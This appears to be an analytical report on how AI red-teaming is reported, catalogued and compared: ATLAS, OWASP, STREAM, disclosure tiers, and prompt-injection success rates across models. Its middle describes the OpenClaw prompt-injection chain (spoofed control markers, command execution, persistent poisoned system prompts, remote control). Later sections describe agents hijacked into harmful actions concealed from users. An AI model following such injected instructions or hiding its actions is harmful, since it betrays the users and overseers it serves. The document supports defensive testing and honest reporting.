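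"Often" and "usually" are too vague to rule out chance. Suppose the testers made five image requests and five typed ones, and the model complied with three of the image requests and one of the typed ones. It would be fair to say that the model often complied with image requests and usually refused typed ones. But if those four successes had fallen at random among the ten requests, three or more would have landed in the image group about 26% of the time. If the model had instead complied with 60 of 100 image requests and 20 of 100 typed ones, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Microsoft may well have had numbers like the second set, since it calls the image input "much more vulnerable", but readers can't check.

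The missing retest also weakens the diagnosis. Microsoft attributes the failure to insufficient safety training, which is plausible, but the case doesn't report that more training solved the problem. The model might instead have needed a filter that reads text in images.

The written method also clears up an ambiguity in the labels. Microsoft files the technique under prompt injection, using a code from ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but calls it a jailbreak in the case's title. "Jailbreak" fits better because the user who sends the picture also wants the forbidden answer. A reader who searched only by code could mistake the technique for an attack on an innocent user.

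### STREAM, a standard for a neighbouring kind of test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) already provides a detailed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in system cards. It sets out 28 criteria, informed by consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum level and one point for meeting it in full. On safeguards, for example, a developer meets the minimum by stating which ones were active and whether the testers tried to get round them. For full credit, it must also say how rigorous the attempts were, or why nobody made any.

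Several criteria would suit red teaming too. Developers should say what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance with a credible outsider. They should report how long their safety staff had to consider the results before release, and describe any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer can score well with a badly designed test if the report lets readers see the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that the criteria aren't sufficient for red teaming. A developer can describe a benchmark by giving the number of questions and a typical example, but a red team's report has to explain how one attempt led to the next.

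*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts graded most of the tests independently, all three authors settled the differences, and the companies had a chance to object. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one card. No card met the other seven, which included printing a sample question and stating what would have falsified the conclusion.

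On one virology test, Google gave margins of error but not human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each company could have improved its card by copying a competitor, but they had little time because all three cards came out within about ten weeks. STREAM did not exist yet either.

The same virology test shows how much a detail of method can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version where each question has one right answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which a model must pick out every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Because OpenAI had stated which version it used, a careful reader could at least ask whether the easier format made progress harder to see.

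No developer seems to have formally adopted STREAM since its publication in August 2025. Companies may be reluctant to give outsiders a scoring sheet on which they lose points for every omission. The work involved is unlikely to be the reason, because McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template and found, when they wrote sample answers, that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

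### Three versions of one report

A complete red-team record would contain material that nobody should post online. A developer can write the full record once and prepare separate versions for the public, peer companies and governments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) offers a starting point for reporting on biological tests, including red-team exercises.

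The Forum recommends publishing the research question, the general method, the testers' backgrounds, the main findings and the study's limitations. Full threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of results should go only to trusted networks, which can include government agencies, researchers and other AI developers. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets should stay with those who need them to reduce the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator and sometimes a national-security agency. The Forum would allow wider sharing of a vulnerability once the developer has fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

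For a case like Microsoft's, the public version could name the model once it was fixed, describe the attack in general terms and give the counts before and after the fix. Peer companies could also receive the wording and layout of the images that worked, so they could test their own models. Governments could receive the harmful answers as well, and learn of a dangerous flaw before the fix was ready.

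The rules for sharing with peer companies are not entirely clear. Under the Frontier Model Forum's brief, a company would not share an unfixed biological vulnerability even with trusted networks. It could tell them that a model had one, but not name the model or describe the method. *FMF Information-Sharing* reports that the Forum's member companies signed an agreement in the same month to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. A member that finds a new jailbreak for biological questions could reasonably withhold it under the brief or share it under the agreement.

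The Forum also lets the results affect how much a developer publishes. If a model turns out to have a serious exploitable flaw, the developer may withhold the model's name, the analysis and even the main findings. This is sensible for safety, but it makes the worst results the least likely to appear in public, and readers can't tell whether a developer withheld details out of caution or embarrassment. The Forum notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. That would help readers check such claims, but they still wouldn't learn about bad results that developers withhold.

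Outside reviewers can partly solve the problem of withheld details. Under STREAM, a developer that withholds sensitive details can still get credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. SecureBio lets developers ask it to remove confidential business information from its reports, but not to hide unfavourable findings, and it states whether any cuts materially affect its conclusions. A red-team case study should include a similar statement, a sentence or two long, so that readers know whether the omissions matter.

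### The objection that detail helps attackers

Some companies will still say that vague case studies are the safest. ISED warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook". The Frontier Model Forum says that just drawing attention to a way of misusing AI for biology could give someone the idea. Publishing test questions can also make them less useful for testing later models.

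These are good reasons to withhold working attacks, dangerous answers and most private test questions, but much weaker reasons to withhold the rest of the record. Feffer and colleagues make this point about costs, and it also holds for most lists of what a team did and didn't test. A bank learns something useful from a statement like "we spent $80,000 and did not test account takeover", which gives a thief very little help in taking over an account.

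Naming untested areas carries some risk, because it may tell an attacker where to look first. However, attackers can try a chatbot in Tamil without reading that nobody tested it in that language, and customers who speak Tamil have a strong interest in knowing. A developer could name the broad area publicly and tell only the government about a specific gap that it expects to be dangerous.

Developers can also report how much effort they put into red-teaming without revealing their techniques. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company says that its red team spent six weeks and 240 person-hours developing attacks, including 47 jailbreaking techniques. Readers can judge the team's effort from these figures, but attackers would still have to develop the techniques themselves. The Forum's brief likewise suggests that the hours spent drawing out a model's abilities may be suitable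 for publication.

Microsoft's image case suggests that secrecy isn't the main reason for the gaps. The company published the attack, with an illustration, but left out the number of attempts, the success rate and any retest. Those details would have given other developers a result to compare with their own, with almost no benefit to attackers.

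## How catalogues of attacks and testing guides are built and used

A team with a new product can use a catalogue to look up what has gone wrong elsewhere, and a testing guide to plan and run a red-teaming exercise. Both should save the team from having to discover every attack on its own.

### How an attack gets into MITRE ATLAS

Microsoft's red team labels its attacks with codes from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is what the attacker wants at one stage, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as prompt injection. A mitigation is a defence, and a case study breaks an attack into steps and matches them to techniques.

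Anyone can propose a case study for MITRE ATLAS. In 2022, MITRE put a form on its website that turned a contributor's answers into a structured file, which the contributor then emailed to the ATLAS team. MITRE (2022) asked for attacks that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine-learning system, by exposing something secret, corrupting the system's behaviour or stopping it working. The target had to be a commercial or production system, and the contributor needed permission to share the details. The ATLAS team reviewed the file and replied with feedback. MITRE has since added ways to submit techniques and mitigations, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026).

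MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021) explains that the ATLAS website checks an uploaded case study against a schema, a formal description of the fields the file should contain. This automated check catches a badly formed file, but people have to judge whether the attack happened and whether the contributor chose the right techniques.

In September 2025, MITRE began rating the evidence behind each technique at one of three levels (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it in an incident. An older case study, of an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, would meet the highest level. MITRE (2023) says the attack caused losses of more than $77 million. Users can now filter the catalogue by these ratings.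 But a rating applies to the technique in general, so a company can't tell from "realized" how often the attack works or whether it would work on the company's own product.

ATLAS grew slowly at first, from 15 case studies in March 2022 to 33 in September 2025. A more recent count by EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, puts the total at 57. MITRE has also moved to monthly releases. CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* lists version 2026.05, last modified on 27 May 2026.

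Much of ATLAS's recent growth came from a project in which sixteen companies helped MITRE add more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies. Most of the companies Cunningham and Dotter list are banks, security firms and other businesses that use AI or protect it. Microsoft is the only one of the sixteen that co-founded the Frontier Model Forum. ATLAS is therefore more likely to improve testing at companies that build products on other people's models than at companies that train the models.

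Security companies also have a commercial reason to contribute. Trend Micro announced its accepted case study, AML.CS0028, as "rare and highly impactful" in a post that also promotes its security platform. The case shows how an attacker could poison an AI model by tampering with container registries, the online stores from which companies load packaged software. Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed registries, 70% of which let outsiders upload files. These findings are useful whatever the motive for publishing them. But vendors will naturally submit the attacks that their products detect, so the mix of cases in ATLAS is a poor guide to which attacks are most common.

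A company that has suffered an attack has less reason to publicise it. MITRE therefore opened a separate channel in 2024, where anyone can report an incident and a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. A MITRE manager told IT Brew (2024) that the form has few required fields to make it easy to use. But a quick report will probably omit much of what a full case study should record, such as how long the attack took and whether the fix worked.

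### From a booby-trapped web page to a test plan

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can use a person's applications and files without constant supervision. In early 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed how a web page could take it over. The page contained a hidden prompt injection that imitated the special markers OpenClaw uses to control its model. The model mistook the page's text for legitimate instructions and silently called a tool that can run any command. The resulting script then added malicious instructions to the agent's future system prompts, which the model receives before each conversation. From then on, the attacker could send the agent new commands from a remote server.

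MITRE dates the HiddenLayer case, entry AML.CS0051, to 3 February 2026. MITRE (2026) examined the attack together with three other OpenClaw problems that the security community had reported, and published the results on 9 February. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, a third-party copy of the entry, divides the attack into 18 steps that use 17 techniques.

Splitting the attack into steps makes it possible to reuse it on a different product. A team testing the email assistant against an outside fraudster wouldn't need OpenClaw or HiddenLayer's script. It could test each stage separately:

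1. Put a harmless instruction in an email or a linked page, and disguise it with imitation control markers. The attack succeeds if the assistant calls a tool that the user didn't ask for.
2. Ask the assistant to do something it should need permission for, such as forwarding a dummy invoice to an address the testers own.
3. Try to make it save the instruction, then start a new session the next day and see whether it still obeys.
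4. Change the instruction on a server the testers control, and check whether the assistant follows the new version.

A product that fails only at the first stage is much safer than one that fails at all four, and a single success rate would hide the difference. The testers could also use the entry to decide what to test next. For prompt injection, MITRE recommends filtering the model's inputs and outputs and restricting which tools an agent may call while it is handling untrusted data, so the testers could turn on these defences and repeat the attack. For some other techniques in the OpenClaw report, including changing the agent's settings to disable its security features, MITRE listed the defence as "Still Under Investigation". It is reasonable to publish an attack before the defence when researchers have already made the attack public, but some users of the catalogue will find a problem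 they can't yet fix.

MITRE is trying to automate turning catalogue entries into tests. In 2023, it released add-ons that let Caldera, its free tool for simulating attackers, carry out ATLAS techniques. Cunningham and Dotter describe newer scripts that attack an organisation's chatbot with prompt injection. The scripts let the tester choose the model, and MITRE plans to release them publicly.

Other companies have already reused the OpenClaw entries, making the evidence less clear. In all four of MITRE's cases, researchers found or demonstrated the problem, and PromptRiskDB's copy of the HiddenLayer entry labels it an exercise. Adversa AI, a security vendor, includes the HiddenLayer case in a list of eight attack scenarios cross-referenced to MITRE's and OWASP's codes, a handy format for testers. But Adversa AI also says that "These attacks are happening now", and its examples include a poisoned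 add-on that MITRE describes as a proof of concept. Some of this confusion comes from MITRE, which calls the four cases "incidents". The original entries are a better source for checking whether criminals use an attack.

### Guides that describe the whole exercise

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. Its guide to red teaming generative AI began on 7 June 2024 as a short draft that called the subject "still a black art". Comments from colleagues led to two more versions within a week, according to the revision history in OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative* (2024). The finished guide came out in January 2025, and OWASP (2025) invited readers to suggest changes in an open Slack channel.

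OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work into four parts. For the email assistant, a team would look for weaknesses in the model, then in the prompts and filters around it, then in the wider system that stores and sends mail. Finally, it would look at how people or other AI agents could manipulate the assistant while it is running. The guide has a checklist for each part and appendices on metrics, tools and tasks for testing agents. It advises beginners to start with the most important product or the one that handles sensitive data, and to test again after every fix.

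The guide's recommendations rest mainly on its contributors' judgement, whereas ATLAS requires each technique to have worked in an attack, at least in research. A chapter on how influential AI organisations run their red teams identifies them only as "Organization A" to "Organization E", so readers can't easily check the descriptions. OWASP itself called the guide "a high-level, introductory primer". OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page now lists a newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* above it. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the manual has eight phases, starting with planning and scoping.

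Sponsors help pay for OWASP's work on AI, and several have sold AI security products. OWASP (2026) lists five former sponsors that larger companies have bought, and says this shows how its frameworks have shaped the market. It also publishes a guide to vendors and tools. Sponsors that sell security products gain if buyers believe they need more testing. Open drafting limits this conflict of interest, since anyone can object to a recommendation that favours one company's product, but it does less to stop all the vendors from agreeing that customers should buy more.

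The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, published the first version of its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* in 2024 and a revision six months later, in March 2025. The main text takes a team through three processes, an annex explains how to carry them out, and a supplement gives examples of the documents the team should produce. Those examples may be the most useful part for a company that has never run a red team, because the company can adapt them instead of designing its own documents. The English translation tells readers to check the original for accuracy, which is a small obstacle for companies abroad.

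The Frontier Model Forum publishes separate briefs on subjects it chooses, so there are no entries to submit or revise. Its briefs are most useful for questions that the other guides barely cover, such as how much to disclose about a dangerous biological result.

| | How material gets in | Evidence behind it | Who checks it | Version | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone can propose an entry | Research, a realistic demonstration or a real incident, rated for each technique | The ATLAS team, after software checks the format | Monthly releases; 2026.05 dates from May 2026 | Dedicated techniques and four OpenClaw cases |
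| OWASP guide | Contributors draft it and anyone can comment | Mainly contributors' judgement | Other contributors | Guide 1.0, January 2025; Manual 1.0 is newer | An appendix in the guide; a separate list of agent tests in 2026 |
| Japanese guide | The institute writes it | Describes a process, not individual attacks | The institute | 1.10, March 2025 | Predates the OpenClaw cases |
| Forum briefs | The Forum chooses a subject | Varies by brief | The Forum | Eighteen briefs by September 2026 | Security practices for agents are among the subjects |

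A guide's publication date matters most when a team is testing agents. OWASP's 2025 guide and the Japanese revision both came out about a year before researchers took over OpenClaw, so a team testing a similar product should add the newer ATLAS cases to whichever guide it follows. General advice on choosing a target, assembling a team and writing up findings will stay useful for longer.

### Collections that leave the judging to the reader

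Some projects aim to gather as much guidance as possible. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) first condensed 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents into 258. CSET's *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) then matched these with more than 1,200 papers, reports and other resources that explain how to follow them. It sorted the recommendations by stage of adoption, the part of the organisation or system they affect, and the team likely to do the work.

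This helps because, as Crichton and colleagues found, organisations face too many documents, which often overlap or conflict, use inaccessible language and set goals without explaining how to reach them. But testing is only one of eighteen groups of tasks in the CSET guide and takes up four pages. A red team could use those pages to find reading material, but would then have to decide for itself which methods work. The researchers stopped collecting material in late 2025 and call the result a snapshot, so it can't include the OpenClaw cases and will become more outdated unless someone updates it.

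The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI but has not vetted or endorsed them, according to a disclaimer on each page. One page, OECD's *AI red team service*, advertises a service that tests AI systems at every stage from design to operation. The seller describes the service in several paragraphs, but the page has no use cases, only an invitation for users to add one.

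By about mid-2025, MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies into ATLAS in about five years, so a company could easily face an attack that wasn't in it. CSET found 1,200 resources, but a company can't assume that all of them are good. A collection like this is a sensible place to look for tools, but a curated catalogue like ATLAS is a better basis for a test plan. For a buyer who has only the OECD page, OWASP's separate criteria for evaluating red-teaming vendors would be a good next step.

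### Why red teams don't follow the advice they have

Better catalogues will do little if companies don't let their testers use them properly. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI, manage that work, or work closely with those who do it. They included staff at technology companies, contractors, university researchers and people on government projects. Most were young, more than half had under a year's experience, and only two were women. The researchers found them through social networks and asked early participants to suggest others.

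The most common obstacle was timing. Eleven participants said testing began only after developers had built the software, sometimes just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes and a late launch. One tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the blue team (the defenders) win. Another broke into the back end of a weather-forecasting system and paused the sensors that fed it. His managers had liked his team's earlier fake disaster reports and considered using them for publicity, but now they angrily ordered the attacks to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it.

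Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. They also describe "mediocracy", their term for doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company didn't want to be the least compliant firm in its industry, but would settle for "the second least". She thought that being the safest would make the product worse for customers, and that being second to last was enough to escape the regulator's attention.

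Their third obstacle is inertia, which sets in when testers become too familiar with a system and its defences. Internal testers knew how their colleagues had trained the model and tended to look for faults in that training, which made their attacks predictable. Red teams were also often small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Automated tools didn't make up for this, because 11 of 15 participants had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on the ones available.

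Seventeen interviews can't show how common these problems are, and the long lists of forbidden words partly reflect Chinese rules on online content. The study also doesn't test any particular catalogue. But managers everywhere face pressure to launch on time, and have the same reasons to dislike a serious finding in the last week. The testers who were told to stop needed an earlier start and a manager willing to delay the product, rather than a better list of attacks. A testing guide can recommend these changes but can't make them happen.

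### Old attacks, missing harms and box-ticking

A catalogue can only contain attacks that someone has already found and reported, and a team that spends its week working through them has less time to invent others. MITRE has responded by publishing faster. It has published a case six days after the attack was demonstrated, and monthly releases should help with less urgent attacks.

The interviews suggest that managers can also make the opposite mistake. One told his red team to use its imagination and avoid any strategy already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. This is a bad assumption, because a developer may have blocked only the published wording of an attack, and Microsoft's red team has found that simple attacks usually suffice. Ren and colleagues also worry that defenders who see a list of attacks in advance will prepare for exactly those attacks, making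 the red team's work less productive. For customers, though, defences against every known attack are a good result. It makes sense to run known attacks automatically, with varied wording, and save most of the testers' time for new ones.

Harms to society are harder to record in an attack catalogue. ATLAS takes its structure from computer security, where there is an attacker, a target and a clear moment of success. OWASP points out that generative AI often lacks that clear moment. The theft of an administrator's password is easy to define, but a model's answers vary between attempts, so testers have to decide how many bad answers count as a failure. Some harms also have no attacker. Microsoft's testers asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss to look for stereotypes that any ordinary user might receive. That case involves no break-in, so it would not fit easily under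 the entry rules MITRE set in 2022.

One reply is that ATLAS doesn't need to cover everything. Security teams value it because it describes what attackers do, and adding every kind of social harm could make it less useful to them. OWASP's guide includes bias, toxic language and misinformation, and notes that a company may need separate experts for these. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* found that agreeing on scope in advance is a weaker habit in AI red teams than in cybersecurity. Doing so in writing would help here too, because a team would have to acknowledge leaving out social harms.

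Wider scope doesn't help much if testers don't know whom they are protecting. When Ren and colleagues asked participants whom they had in mind, the answers were vague, ranging from teenagers to "only consumers" of one shopping platform. Few had used any research on real users. One who had reported something no list of attack techniques would have revealed, that older people who received false information from an AI weather or disaster alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. In its report on red teaming in the public interest, the research institute Data & Society calls for the people a system affects to take part in testing it. According to Ren and colleagues' summary, these people contribute personal experience of what counts as harmful and give red teams allies outside the company, who are often freer to speak up. Involving them also takes time and money, and outsiders can't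 test a product unless its developer gives them access.

Testers with the same habit of relying on lists treat catalogue entries as checklists. At one social media company, managers divided a list of keywords among four people, who each checked whether a comment-writing AI system would use their share of the words. They discussed only those words, so a cruel comment containing none of them could presumably have passed. OWASP's guide also contains checklists, and a company could tick every box with a weak attempt at each attack.

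Checklists are still useful. Four part-time interns will probably find more with a good list than without one, and a customer can at least ask a supplier which items it tested. Crichton and colleagues tell organisations to treat their recommendations as a baseline and to work out where their own product needs more. The wording of an item also matters. A team told to "check that the assistant refuses these 50 prompts" may stop after 50 prompts. A list can just as easily include "Try to get a customer's invoice to an outside address, and record every route you tried", which a tester can't complete without thinking like an attacker.

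## Why red-team results are hard to compare between developers

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has at least three published attack success rates for prompt injection. It fails on 0.05% of attempts by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). About 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. Gray Swan's attacks had a 27.0% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. All three figures may be correct, but a company could make the model look hundreds of times safer by quoting the lowest instead of the highest.

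Even if two developers use the same list of attacks from a catalogue, their measured success rates will also depend on the attackers' skill, the number of attempts, the definition of success, the grader, the active safeguards and the requests in the test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a drug trial that measures two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on an old one. A higher survival rate for the new drug would not show that it works better. The paper reports that some well-known jailbreak studies make a similar mistake.

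### How extra attempts can reverse a ranking

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and no attempt affects any other. An attacker who makes k attempts gets nothing only if they all fail, which has a probability of (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

One hypothetical email assistant, Model A, complies with any given harmful request in 2% of attempts. Another, Model B, always complies with a particular 10% of harmful requests and never with the rest.

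| Attempts at each request | Model A: requests that succeed at least once | Model B: requests that succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 15 | 26% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 150 | 95% | 10% |

A looks five times safer than B with one attempt, but B looks safer from the sixth attempt on. If one developer allowed one attempt and another allowed 50, both could report honest results and still leave customers with the wrong impression of which product was better.

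The choice between A and B depends on the attacker. If a fraudster sends the same booby-trapped email to 1,000 customers, he will take over about 20 copies of A. With B, he will take over all 1,000 or none, depending on whether his request is among the 10%. B is probably easier to repair, because its failures happen every time and testers can reproduce them.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an earlier study that compared two jailbreak methods but gave one many more attempts than the other. The study reported that the first method succeeded on 89% of requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2 model and the second on 31%. The first method produced 392 answers to each request and used the most promising one, while the second produced only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

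They then tried 160 plain requests from another study without a jailbreak. They put each request to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, with the randomness setting turned up high. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the other study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different grader. Llama 2 is an old model, but repeated attempts also raise the chance of at least one success on newer models. A developer that reports a jailbreak's success rate over many attempts should also report the rate for repeating the plain requests.

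### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula works for Model A because every attempt has the same chance of success. For Model B, it turns an average success rate of 10% into a 99.5% chance of success within 50 attempts, when the true figure is still 10%. Using the average overstates how much repetition helps whenever some requests are harder than others.

A model can also shift from one pattern towards the other without its average changing much. When Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness of Llama 2's answers, the success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others that had almost never worked now had a small chance, which can be enough to succeed once in 49 attempts. A test with one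 attempt per request would have missed most of this change.

Attempts may also depend on each other because of how the attacker works. Automated attack tools tend to reuse a trick once it has worked, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). A developer may learn little more from fifty rewordings of one idea than from a single attempt. But when a skilled person learns from every refusal, their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their earlier ones. If the provider suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, the attacker may not get to make fifty attempts.

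A team that fails in all 150 independent attempts can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 2%, but not that it is zero. If the rate were 2%, the chance of 150 failures in a row would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5%. At a rate just below 2%, well over half of attackers who tried 50 times would still succeed at least once.

Even that limit holds only if the team spread its attempts across many requests. If it made 150 attempts on just three randomly chosen requests, 50 on each, it would have a 73% chance of missing all of Model B's weak spots. So a developer should report how many different requests it tested as well as the total number of attempts.

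### Better attackers, same model

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much the attackers' skill matters. It describes attacks on an AI agent that used Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested in AgentDojo, a free set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across hidden instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries them out.

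The upgraded Sonnet resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor, with the strongest succeeding 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red teamers from Britain's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using a random sample of office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had set aside, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack environments, so they did not just exploit quirks of a few office tasks.

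The model didn't change between the two results. A developer could have run the old attacks and published the 11% in good faith, while a competitor with a better red team published 81% for an equally secure product. This discourages investment in red-teaming, because a company with a strong red team will look worse than one without, at least until it fixes what the team finds.

CAISI also repeated each attack 25 times, using five tasks that an attacker might want carried out. These ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had had the same, independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time, as most do against Model B.

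The average also didn't show which attacks worked. The agent often ran a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer, but it rarely carried out the whole theft and ransom. Another agent with the same 57% average could be much safer if the attacks that worked mostly made it send harmless emails. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately.

OpenAI's more recent test of GPT-Red produced a similar gap. According to The Decoder, GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from a public prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, and a program can make many more attempts than a person, so persistence may explain some of the difference. Still, a determined attacker could clearly succeed more often than human testers do.

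### Thirteen models in one competition

The competition that OpenAI copied is probably the best public comparison of how well different developers' models resist prompt injection. Gray Swan ran it for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. CAISI helped analyse the results, and the AI Security Institute was among the sponsors. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from nine companies, and that 8,648 of them succeeded.

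Each participant could write one item that the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or a section of a web page. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly what they had to make the agent do. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a language model graded the agent's final answer. Gray Swan hid the models' names so that participants could not pick a target by its reputation.

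Participants in a large-scale red-teaming competition broke all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences in testing are unlikely to explain these gaps, because most models faced between 130 and 160 people and the models' ranking stayed largely the same throughout the competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt.

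The attack success rate reported by Dziemian and colleagues depends heavily on how it is defined. They divided successful attacks by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Participants saw each response before deciding whether to submit an attack for grading, and they submitted only 67,634. Dividing the same successful attacks by submissions would have given 12.8%, four times as much.

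The rule that agents had to hide the attack also made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those cases also passed the test for concealment. For Claude Opus 4.5, about a quarter passed. Without the concealment rule, Gemini's rate would have roughly doubled and Claude's roughly quadrupled. Claude's rate would still have been well below Gemini's, but by a much smaller factor.

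Counting scenarios instead of attempts makes the results look different. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Anthropic could truthfully advertise a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, while a competitor could cite the 35% of scenarios in which attackers beat Claude. The second figure is more relevant to a company worried about a patient attacker with one goal.

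After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model, and the order of the weakest models changed. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the hardest to attack, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the easiest. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini, 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

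The reruns also showed that a model's score can depend on which model the test attacks were developed against. The 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. If a developer builds a benchmark by attacking a weak model, a strong model may get a nearly perfect score only because the attacks are too easy for it to resist.

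The competition's organisers acknowledge some faults. They turned off step-by-step reasoning in most models, to be fair to models without it, but left it on in three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. That may have affected the results, since Moonshot's Kimi K2 model resisted the rerun attacks slightly better with reasoning than without it. Participants could also choose where to spend their time, and a few skilled ones had a large influence. Developers helped pay for the competition, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, though hidden names and automatic checks left little room for favouritism.

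Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use. They call the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers usually know less about the agent's task. GPT-Red's results suggest that this is too reassuring, since an attacker with less information but a much better method could well do more damage than the average competitor. The comparison between models is more reliable than any individual rate.

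### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on the same day in August. Each company tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and each relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could finish the work. Both companies warned readers not to treat the results as a fair comparison of the models.

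Running the same attacks on two models isn't a fair comparison if the attackers practised on only one of them. Some of OpenAI's tests favoured Claude. In one, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations that human red-teamers had found would get particular OpenAI models to break their instructions. Claude did slightly better than o3. OpenAI (2025) says this was to be expected, since the testers had aimed the conversations at OpenAI's models and Claude may have weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

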